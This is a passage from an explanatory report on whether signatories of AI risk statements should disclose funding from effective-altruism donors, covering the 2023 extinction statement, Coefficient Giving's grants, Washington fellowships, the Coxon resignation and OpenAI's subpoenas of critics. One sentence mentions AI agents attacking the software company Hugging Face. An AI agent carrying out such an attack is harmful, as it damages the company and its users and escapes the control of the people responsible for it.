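# Whether signatories of AI risk statements should disclose funding from effective-altruism donors

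## The statements, the funders and the proposal

An AI risk statement is a public text that warns of severe harm from artificial intelligence and lists the people who endorse it, called signatories. The organiser is the body that drafts the text, collects the names and publishes them. Such statements became a regular part of the debate over AI in 2023. In March of that year, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (Goudarzi, 2023). Organisers were still publishing such statements in 2026, when the letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared.

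Most of these statements are short and contain little argument, so readers who cannot judge the technical question have little to go on except the names. Some critics therefore want to know more about the signatories, particularly whether they have taken research money from donors linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritises preventing human extinction, and donors close to it have been interested in the dangers of advanced AI for about ten years. Some of the researchers an organiser would most want as signatories may therefore have done work funded by those donors.

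### The statement of 30 May 2023

The demand for disclosure arose in a discussion of the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The statement includes no evidence, no estimate of how likely extinction is and no policy. In a short preamble, the Center explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might help them to do so. It also hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously, and for that purpose the list of signatories mattered at least as much as the sentence they signed.

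*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the signatories by their credentials. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and people who wrote the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, as did a former president of Estonia and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

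Such a broad coalition depended on the statement saying very little. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, announced it under the title *Statement on AI Extinction* on LessWrong, an online forum largely about reasoning and AI risk. One reader there remarked that the more a text asserts, the more likely it is that someone the organiser wants will disagree with part of it. Because the statement was so short, two people could also sign it and mean rather different things by it, which happened within two days.

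The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, says it confirmed signatories by email or through personal contact. Someone helping with the work gave more detail on LessWrong, in reply to a complaint below *Statement on AI Extinction* that new names were slow to appear and that this was the second such effort to struggle with signatures. They said that signatories had to confirm from a work email address, that some overlooked the message, and that the team looked again at submissions whose addresses did not establish who had sent them. The team also published only the names it considered notable enough, to give the list more authority. The steps described checked signatories' identity and notability, and none concerned money.

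The published list reflects those priorities. The Center printed each signatory's post and employer beside their name, along with one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Thirty of the first fifty people are labelled "AI Scientists". Twenty of the fifty hold posts at companies that build AI systems, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, and another twenty-two are listed with a university or research institute. The remaining eight include a congressman, a former United Nations official and Hendrycks himself. Ilya Sutskever's entry shows that he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, but not what shares he held. Professors are listed with their post and university, without the sources of their research funding.

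### Who the EA funders are

Coefficient Giving is the largest grantmaker with links to EA. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and the 2023 proposal uses that name. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, traces it to 2011 and to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, whose fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away so far. It is on course to give $2 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025, when its giving came to about a tenth of the Gates Foundation's.

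Those totals cover every cause, including large sums for global health and farm animal welfare. One example of AI safety funding is the $36 million that Coefficient Giving granted in November 2025 to Redwood Research, an organisation it had helped to start. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI brought Redwood in to analyse an attack by AI agents on the software company Hugging Face. Berger said that this sort of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He was defending his own grants, but if he is even roughly right, researchers who want to work on these questions outside a company or a government institute have few other sources of funding.

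How the money is routed affects what a disclosure would have to say. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and choose the grants, but much of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The staff also advise other philanthropists, more than twenty of them by 2024. A scientist may therefore hold a grant that Coefficient Giving selected and someone else paid for, and could truthfully say that the payment came from another source. The pool of donors may soon grow considerably. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and is likely to be a main channel for the wealth that public share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI would release. Berger rejected the suggestion that Coefficient Giving was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation".

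The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a smaller grantmaker that distributes money in rounds, chiefly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn and Moskovitz both signed the May 2023 statement, and both have invested in Anthropic. Regranting bodies take money from larger funders and pass it on in smaller sums, often to individuals. Together, these funders have become distinct enough that scholars of philanthropy treat them as a sector, as Campos and Schiff do in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.

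Much of this giving is on the public record. Coefficient Giving keeps an online database showing each grant's recipient, amount and purpose, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the results of its rounds. The entries generally name the organisation that received the money but seldom the people it then paid, so a reader looking for a grant that paid a signatory must know where that person was working at the time.

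### The proposal on LessWrong

The proposal came from Jeff Caruso, who wrote *Inside Cyber Warfare* and is a former contractor for the CIA's Open Source Center. In the LessWrong discussion of the statement, another reader had pointed out that the security expert Bruce Schneier, a signatory, had published "something like a retraction" on his blog. Caruso took this as support for his view that a petition was the wrong instrument. He argued that it would have more impact to survey these public figures and set out the risks and how probable each of them thought those risks were. He added that a disclaimer should identify the people who had accepted research money from Open Philanthropy or from "any other EA-affiliated non-profit".

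Caruso's request for disclosure was a single sentence added to another suggestion. He did not allege that any particular signatory had taken such money or had changed a view because of it. His other remarks show a settled interest in the subject. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he called the amount of insider information and conflicts of interest in AI safety "kind of mind boggling" and asked for more informed reporting on it. He also picked out a $230,000 Open Philanthropy grant to a researcher who was to build a database of attempts to misuse large language models. He wanted to know whether users would consent to the sharing of their data and whether anyone would notify them of an entry. He had emailed the funder but had received no reply when he wrote. The grant's existence, size and purpose were public, but he had no account of how the work would be done.

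Schneier's post only partly supports the remark about a retraction, because he rejected the word "extinction" but still agreed with the statement's ranking of priorities. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published on 1 June 2023, he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which he took seriously without seeing cause for panic, and he had understood the statement to mean that. Headlines about extinction in the *New York Times* and on the BBC surprised him. He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements. He still thought that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He also agreed with three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan,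 that the more urgent harms of AI deserve more weight.

The post does not discuss funding. Schneier's case supports the survey, because a question about the probability of extinction would have shown how much his view differed from those of some other signatories. It does not support the disclaimer, because readers would have misunderstood him in the same way even if the organiser had published all of the signatories' grants.

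A survey might have resembled the one proposed in another comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*. The organiser would list the risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, mark each one as actual or theoretical, and ask the 300 or so "luminaries" to rate its probability. The answers would probably have been far apart. In the same discussion, one participant put the probability of catastrophe from AI at 70 per cent, while another cited an estimate of 2 per cent from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and signed the statement. Readers would learn more from a table showing that range than from the statement's single sentence. But the table would make a much weaker headline, and an organiser who wanted to show agreement would have had reason to avoid it.

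Caruso's disclaimer set no minimum sum and no period, so a small grant from 2016 would count the same as a laboratory's whole budget in 2023. He also did not specify whether the signatory or the organiser should supply the information. The disclaimer covers only people who accepted money for research. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, would have had nothing to declare, because he gave the money. A lawyer on the staff of an EA-funded advocacy group might have had nothing to declare either.

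The phrase "EA-affiliated" is also hard to apply. Berger told Smith that the EA label has "a lot of baggage", but that the movement's aim of using reason and evidence to help others remains close to the core of Coefficient Giving's work. Many of his staff come from outside the movement, he added, and his organisation pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. An outsider would probably call that an affiliation, though a grantee who works on vaccines might be surprised by the description.

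### Ties and competing interests

Critics who speak of a signatory's "ties" to EA may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The plainest tie is money that reaches the signatory. It is direct when the signatory receives a grant, salary or fee from a funder, and indirect when the money comes through an employer, a university centre or a regranting body that the funder supports. A researcher on Redwood's payroll who signs a statement has an indirect tie to Coefficient Giving, and a rather strong one, given the size of the grant to Redwood. A professor whose university houses an EA-funded centre in another department has at most a very weak one. Caruso's sentence clearly covers direct ties, but whether a salary from a body that depends on such grants counts as accepting money from the funder is open to interpretation.

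Funding for the organiser is a separate matter from funding for the signatories. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety described itself as a non-profit that works to reduce societal-scale risks from AI through research, field-building and advocacy, but it did not name its donors. If an EA funder pays part of such an organiser's budget, it has helped to bring the statement about and may have influenced its wording and the choice of people to approach. That is relevant to judging the statement as a whole, but it is no reason to think that Schneier, or a retired professor of engineering at Stanford, received any money. The organiser could disclose its own funding in a single line at the foot of the page, whereas disclosing the signatories' funding would mean asking several hundred people about it.

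A person can belong to the EA movement, sharing its common views, attending its conferences and giving away a tenth of their salary, without ever receiving a grant. Another may take the money without caring about the movement, like the vaccine developers Berger mentioned among his own staff. Membership may well explain more than a grant does about why someone signs a warning about extinction. But membership is a matter of conviction, and requiring signatories to declare their convictions demands much more of them than asking who paid for their research.

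A competing interest, also called a conflict of interest, is a relationship that could influence what an author says, or that others could reasonably think might influence it. The definition concerns the relationship, not the author's conduct, so reporting a competing interest does not imply wrongdoing. Someone who reached a firm view of AI risk years before taking a grant, and would have signed anyway, can still have one. Shares in a company can also be a competing interest, even without a grant. A travel bursary that a signatory received long ago for unrelated work is a direct tie, but few readers would think it could influence anyone. Because the definition includes what others could reasonably think, the classification depends partly on what a sensible outsider would suspect, and sensible outsiders disagree about how a charity's money affects the people who take it.

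## The case for disclosing these grants

Supporters of disclosure argue that readers need to know about funding to judge how much weight the signatures deserve. An aide in a senator's office who reads a warning of extinction cannot check it, and the organiser does not expect her to. She sees the names of professors and heads of laboratories and concludes that many people who understand the subject have thought about it and are worried. If one foundation had funded the research of a good number of them, and had been worried before they were, she might still believe the warning, but she would treat the signatures as less independent. The organiser can ask signatories about their funding far more easily than she can, so supporters say the organiser should tell her.

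### The argument in premises

Caruso did not set out the reasoning behind his request on LessWrong. As a series of premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most readers of an AI risk statement cannot judge whether its claim is true, so they defer to the signatories.
2. In deferring, they assume that the signatories reached their views independently.
3. A few donors, who already held the view in question, pay for much of the field from which the signatories come.
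4. Readers cannot tell from the list which signatories those donors have paid.
5. Therefore the organiser should say so on the list.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption that supporters tend to leave unstated. Anyone who asks the public to rely on a list of names owes the public any facts that would change how much a sensible person relied on that list, at least when those facts are easy to supply. Hardly anyone would reject this outright, but people disagree about which facts qualify and what counts as easy.

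Premise 1 is fairly safe, since the Center for AI Safety published its list to show how many experts took the risk seriously. Premise 2 matters even if every signatory is honest, because experts who share a source of opinion provide less evidence than experts who judge separately. Suppose five experts each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge separately, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five take their answer from the same source, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time, and a reader learns no more from five names than from one. Real signatories presumably fall somewhere in between. A common funder could make their answers less independent, but so could a common employer or a book they all read when they were young.

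For premise 3, the evidence about organisations is much better than the evidence about individuals. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, an article for the news site Semafor, Matsakis (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. In a March 2025 addition to *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, a running thread, Gooen (2020) wrote that he had the impression that Open Philanthropy paid for the large majority of most EA activity. This is only the impression of one member of the EA movement, and it concerns the movement as a whole rather than AI research. Many signatories of the May 2023 statement drew their salaries from AI companies, so the premise is most plausible for safety research outside those companies.

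Matsakis also gave a good example of premise 4. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that had just begun publishing, got its money from Rethink Priorities, another think tank with ties to EA. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million for work on AI governance. A reader who saw the institute's name beside a signatory's would have had to trace the money back two steps to find Open Philanthropy.

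### What reporters found in Washington

The fullest factual support for the argument comes from reporting in October 2023, none of it chiefly about signatories. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

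The arrangement was legal, and other bodies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that it was a conflict of interest and that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought routing the money through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where it came from. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said, and he asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that was only nominally separate.

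Skaggs is the clearest advocate of disclosure in the article, but he was speaking about fellows. Disclosure is arguably more important for fellows, who may help draft laws, than for signatories, who only lend their names. But someone reading a statement in a newspaper can't ask three hundred signatories who funds them, as a senator could ask a fellow.

The replies were mainly about control. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees on AI policy did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. He denied that the funders or their grantees were motivated by profit. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not select for belief in long-term AI risks. But Bordelon cited an Open Philanthropy document from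 August 2022, which stated that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also stated that the programme valued ideological diversity. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. A supporter of disclosure could reasonably point to these unanswered questions.

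Bordelon mentioned the May 2023 statement only briefly in the article. He noted that the Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, some months before it organised the statement, and that some EA adherents at the leading AI companies had signed it. He did not identify a signatory who had taken research money. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, has since put the Center's total from Coefficient Giving at more than $12 million.

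Matsakis, writing a week after Bordelon, alleged influence but did not call for disclosure. She thought that the new think tanks belonged to one ideological tradition and that lawmakers should also listen to people outside it. Two of her examples show what a disclaimer about grants would miss. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, told her that he was paying for his organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, entirely by himself. Daniel Colson, who had once helped lead an effort to start such student groups at every college, said that anonymous donors from technology and finance had provided the initial funding for his AI Policy Institute. If those accounts are accurate, either man could sign a statement and truthfully report no money from Open Philanthropy.

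Lazzaro (2023) sharpened Bordelon's findings when summarising them for Fortune, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had told Bordelon something similar ("It's all kind of hidden"). Yet Bordelon drew much of his information from the websites of Horizon and Open Philanthropy. Few people in Washington had connected this information, which is a reason to display it where people will see it, though that is not quite the same as secrecy.

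### Complaints about the movement

The objections from the Distributed AI Research Institute, Timnit Gebru's organisation, concern the motives of signatories, above all company executives, and the effect of their warning. They would apply equally to a signatory who had never received a grant, although people sometimes count Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and one of the best-known critics of effective altruism, as a supporter of disclosure. When the 2023 statement came out, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in an interview for Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Baker argued that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts the public and regulators from present harms such as exploited labour and stolen data. The institute also reissued its response to the pause letter of March 2023. That response called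 for regulation to focus on transparency, but from the people and corporations that deploy AI systems.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, pays much more attention to the money. She criticises the movement and the organisations it supports, usually by tracing the funding and publishing it herself. Techdirt, a technology site she contributes to, ran a similar account of EA's origins, according to which the movement "marketed" its giving as support for evidence-based charities serving the global poor. This allegation that the movement misdescribed itself helps the case for disclosure only indirectly, by suggesting that outsiders who hear "effective altruism" may not think of AI at all.

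Other critics object to the movement more broadly. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused EA donors of building a "doomer industrial complex" (Fortune, 2025). Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compared AI safety researchers to people paid to study a future uprising of superintelligent dogs with drones while actual drones fell on shoppers. The joke is about wealth, social circles and priorities, so disclosing grants beneath a statement would not answer it.

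A narrower and more practical complaint concerns organisers. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that Irreplaceable, a campaign recruiting paid student organisers for protests against AI, named an education fund and an action fund on its website but no donors. This comes close to demanding that the campaign disclose its donors, which it could do without asking its supporters anything. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* similarly traced the funding of the organisations behind *Pacing the Frontier*.

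### Goertzel and the Coxon resignation

In September 2026 critics turned to an individual, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. He warned on X on 8 September that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Only Coxon signed the post, so it was not an AI risk statement in the usual sense, but it raised the same question of what readers should know about the person giving the warning.

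In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) alleged that the public had heard a misleading story. He has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, so he is not a neutral party. He granted that Coxon was technically able and seemed sincere in his fears. But he alleged that Coxon had belonged to the EA movement before he worked on large models, had joined the companies to change them from within, and had timed his exit as part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy".

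The financial part of the allegation is small. Goertzel wrote that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a residential college in London for people interested in politics and technology, which had reportedly taken money from two EA funds. He also wrote that Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, relying on the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. He conceded that the exact sum was "online gossip", because the records naming individual recipients no longer seemed to be public. His complaint concerns both Coxon and the movement. He alleged influence and also objected that reports had left out Coxon's background.

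In a Wall Street Journal profile, republished as Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. The profile confirms that some of those people quickly amplified his post, and that some of the groups involved have funders with connections to EA. When a Fox News presenter asked on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon answered "Not at all". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relayed a later Pirate Wires report, based on an email, that a communications firm, DEY., was trying to book an interview for him that same day. Coxon told the Washington Post that he had worked with no organisation before posting, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. If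 the email is genuine, it fits his answer to the Post better than his answer to Fox. Neither he nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires.

None of these answers deals with the scholarship, and help from a publicist is not a grant. The firm's client list is also a poor guide to ideology, since Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* noted that it has included both Gebru and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Pirate Wires argued for disclosure in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. It argued that the public has an interest in knowing who is behind the alarm because a national debate over regulation is under way. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* replied to talk of a conspiracy that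 no manufactured campaign could win 100 million views in a day. That is probably right about the size of the audience, but it doesn't settle who helped.

### Whether a view has followed the money

Supporters' argument for disclosure is weakest if they mean that the grants shaped what signatories said. None of them has shown that a grant changed a signatory's stated view. To show this, they would have to establish what the person thought before the grant and what they said afterwards, and give some reason to believe that the grant caused the change.

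Bordelon's strongest example was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. An Open Philanthropy grant went specifically to Scharre in 2020, and he later advocated licensing for advanced AI. But Bordelon did not report what Scharre thought before 2020, and ChatGPT's release in the meantime changed many people's minds about regulation without foundation funding. Bordelon also cited Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, who circulated a licensing proposal to congressional staff in April 2023, the same month RAND received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI risk. RAND denied any connection. Bordelon described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, and his convictions would explain the proposal at least as well as the grant would. An audit of papers on open models and bioterrorism has looked for problems in funded research, but it did not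 study signatories.

Coxon's history fits the theory badly. According to the Hindustan Times, he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, while still at school, years before the alleged scholarship. He joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining, the stage when a model first learns from huge amounts of data, and stayed when a friend urged him to leave because the work might be dangerous. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher". He then left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI equity, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The shares he gave up were very probably worth more than $20,159. Even in Goertzel's version, Coxon joined the movement before he received the scholarship, so the grant need not have changed his mind and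 would instead be a sign of what he already believed.

Supporters can accept all this and still want the disclaimer, because they think signatories should disclose apparent influence even if nobody has proved actual influence. Stretton objected to the Horizon fellows on the same grounds. He thought it enough that a fellow's backers could conceivably gain from the legislation, and he did not claim that any fellow had altered a bill. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case before anyone has shown that the shares would sway her. The aide reading the list is in a similar position to the parties in that case. She cannot know what motivated the signatories, so she needs to know about circumstances that would make a reasonable person question their impartiality.

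To test whether grants affect what signatories say, researchers would have to compare signatories who took the money with those who did not, which the published lists do not currently allow. Critics who must prove influence before anyone discloses a grant would need the undisclosed information to do so.

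## The case against requiring it

None of the replies on LessWrong addressed Caruso's sentence about funding. Some of the arguments against requiring disclosure come from related disputes, especially one in 2025 over who was paying OpenAI's critics. The rest are a reconstruction of what a reasonable opponent would say.

### Belief before money

People who worry about AI look for funders who share the worry, so readers may learn from a grant only what a signatory already thought. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time staff that campaigns for AI regulation, made a similar point in 2025. OpenAI suspected that a rival was behind Encode's criticism of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Calvin as saying that OpenAI had a hard time believing Encode was "an organization of people who just, like,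 actually care about this". He was talking about money from Elon Musk and other billionaires, not EA grants in particular, but the argument applies to those grants too.

The way funders find grantees supports the view that researchers' concern about AI risk came before their funding. In one call for proposals, Open Philanthropy said it thought extreme risks from AI, including human extinction, were plausible, and invited researchers to apply for money to reduce them. Apart from the money, someone who found the idea absurd would have had little reason to apply.

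Some people who warn about AI have also given up jobs over their concerns. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz cites such departures as evidence that the warnings aren't marketing. He argues that companies seeking publicity would not discourage their staff from talking about the danger. A research grant is also a poor explanation for giving up a job at Google, though Mowshowitz wasn't discussing EA grants.

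Supporters of disclosure can accept all of this. Suppose two equally able researchers finish their doctorates, and only one of them worries about extinction. A foundation that shares her worry funds her work on the subject for ten years, while he works on something else. When an organiser later looks for experts on AI risk, only she qualifies. Neither researcher has changed their mind, but the pool of experts has moved towards the foundation's view. This selection effect would matter to a reader even if every signatory had held the belief before receiving the grant. The objection is a good answer to the claim that donors bought opinions, whatever the evidence shows about whether the beliefs or the grants came first, but Caruso did not make that claim.

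### Grants already on the record

Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, so an opponent could say that Caruso wanted organisers to copy out what anyone can look up. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, used similar reasoning when OpenAI demanded to know who funded him. He told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, that OpenAI could have looked up his organisation's tax return and seen that it took in less than $75,000 the year before. He suggested that such a small income made Musk an unlikely funder.

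His example also shows how little a public record may contain. The return gives the total, but the public copy of such a return generally omits the donors' names. Coefficient Giving's database is much better, though its entries usually name an organisation and not the people it pays. It also covers only part of the field. Coefficient Giving says that Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund run funds and advise donors independently of it, so researchers they support may not appear in the database.

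Even if public records were perfect, someone would still have to search them. If checking one name takes ten minutes, checking 350 takes more than 58 hours, and each reader who wants the answer has to repeat the work, whereas signatories already know who funds them. Open Philanthropy required its own employees who investigate grants to list relationships that might cause a conflict of interest, including former employers and anyone who supports them financially, and to update the list at least once a year. It asked for this even though many of those facts would have been easy enough to find in public records online.

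An organiser could partly answer the objection by linking to the funders' databases at the foot of the statement. This would take almost no effort and would help a determined journalist, but probably not the senator's aide, who has only an afternoon to spend on the question.

### Opinions, studies and prominent names

Another objection, reconstructed here, is that scientific journals' reason for asking about funding does not apply to signatories. Journals ask because a sponsor may benefit from choices that readers never see, such as which patients to enrol in a drug trial, when to stop and which results to report. Someone who endorses a 22-word sentence is expressing an opinion, without making such choices or producing data that a donor could influence.

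Philosophers have lately faced the same question about their own work, which seldom contains data. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open letter in which more than 150 signatories call on philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to the technology industry, as some journals already do. The signatories warn that without disclosure, philosophy risks "problematic influence from commercial interests". They evidently think that money can affect pure argument, perhaps by affecting which questions a philosopher takes up.

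The letter is about companies and journal articles, so it supports a disclaimer about charities and petitions only by analogy. In one respect, though, the case for disclosure is stronger for a petition. The May 2023 statement gives no argument, so a reader who distrusts its signatories can't check their reasoning step by step, as they could with a philosopher's argument.

An opponent might say that the demand has no natural limit, and that residents who petition for a pedestrian crossing will soon have to declare who pays them. Supporters would do well to concede that those residents need not disclose anything, because the case for disclosure depends on organisers offering signatories' names as expert evidence. The Center for AI Safety did this when it labelled some of its signatories "AI Scientists".

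The most prominent signatories are a harder problem for Caruso. This objection is also a reconstruction, but the published list lends it some support, since many signatories work for companies that build AI. The head of Google DeepMind does not need a foundation's grant, and a tenured professor keeps her salary without a foundation's approval. Newspapers wrote about people like these, so the coverage would probably have been much the same if the organiser had left out everyone whose research depended on an EA funder.

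Supporters can reply that signatories without grants lose nothing by saying so, and that the statement would benefit if they did. Tenure also protects less than it seems to, because a professor who doesn't need outside money for herself may still need it for doctoral students, computing or a research centre, and may care about those much more than about a higher salary.

Neither reply justifies the disclaimer as Caruso worded it. A chief executive with a fortune in company shares would have nothing to declare, while a young researcher with a $20,000 grant from an effective-altruism donor would have a note beside her name. Readers might well conclude that she was the one with a conflict of interest. This is a reason to ask signatories about their other interests too, such as pay and shares.

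### Whether the payer matters to the truth

Whether AI could cause human extinction does not depend on who funds the signatories. Logic textbooks warn against rejecting a claim because of who makes it, and an opponent could accuse Caruso of inviting readers to do so. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation raised a similar objection when OpenAI subpoenaed her organisation's documents. She told Field that the subpoenas were drawing attention away from OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Applying her objection to signatories is this report's own inference.

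The objection is right about arguments. If a mathematician publishes a proof, other mathematicians can check each line, so it doesn't matter who paid her. Testimony is different, because a witness who says that the traffic light was red gives the court no proof to check. The court therefore needs to know whether he could see the light and whether the driver is his brother. The May 2023 statement is closer to testimony, because it gives readers a claim and the names of people who believe it. If facts about those people were irrelevant, the organiser would have had no reason to print their positions and employers.

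The objection does show that a disclosure has limited use. A reader who learned that every signatory held an EA grant might have one less reason to believe the warning, but the grants would not be evidence that it was false. They would not change the size of the risk, and she would need other evidence to judge it. Experiments are needed to find out whether readers make this distinction in practice.

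### Dismissal and harassment

Critics can use a list of funding ties to attack signatories instead of answering their arguments. Some people may decline to sign for this reason, especially those with the least protection, such as junior researchers on short contracts. Nobody seems to have raised this objection directly against Caruso's disclaimer, but Calvin and Johnston made the same complaint about OpenAI's demands for their records in 2025. Those demands are the best available evidence of how a powerful opponent may use questions about funding.

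The demands grew out of a lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing company, filed against OpenAI in 2024 over its move towards a for-profit structure. He also tried to buy OpenAI in February 2025. Several non-profits opposed the restructuring too, and OpenAI's lawyers sent them subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents that a party to a lawsuit can serve on outsiders.

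At least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas by the middle of October 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included:

- the Midas Project
- Encode
- the San Francisco Foundation
- Ekō, a campaign group
- the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of March 2023
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
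- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI)

Johnston, Calvin and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, also received subpoenas in their own names. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the list of the company's requests to Encode, and Mowshowitz reproduced all nine in *OpenAI #15*. One was for documents sufficient to show every source of Encode's funding, including who made each contribution, how much they gave and when. Another covered only gifts, grants, loans and investments from Musk. A third was for all documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at AI companies. Encode had worked on the bill, which was still before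 the legislature when the subpoena arrived.

The Midas Project faced a similar demand to identify all its funders, including how much each had given and when. It had also organised an open letter, with more than 10,000 signatures, asking OpenAI to be more open about the restructuring. Field reported that the group's correspondence about the letter contained private information about signatories, which OpenAI would have received if Johnston had complied in full.

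OpenAI defended the subpoenas as a matter of transparency. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether those funders held shares in its competitors. According to Al-Sibai in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, the funders OpenAI had in mind may have included Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, so its questions overlapped with Caruso's.

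Kwon wrote in OpenAI's defence that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not "fully disclosed" its funding, so OpenAI had legitimate questions about whom Encode was working with. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said the demand for "all" documents on SB 53 was standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate down, and he denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill.

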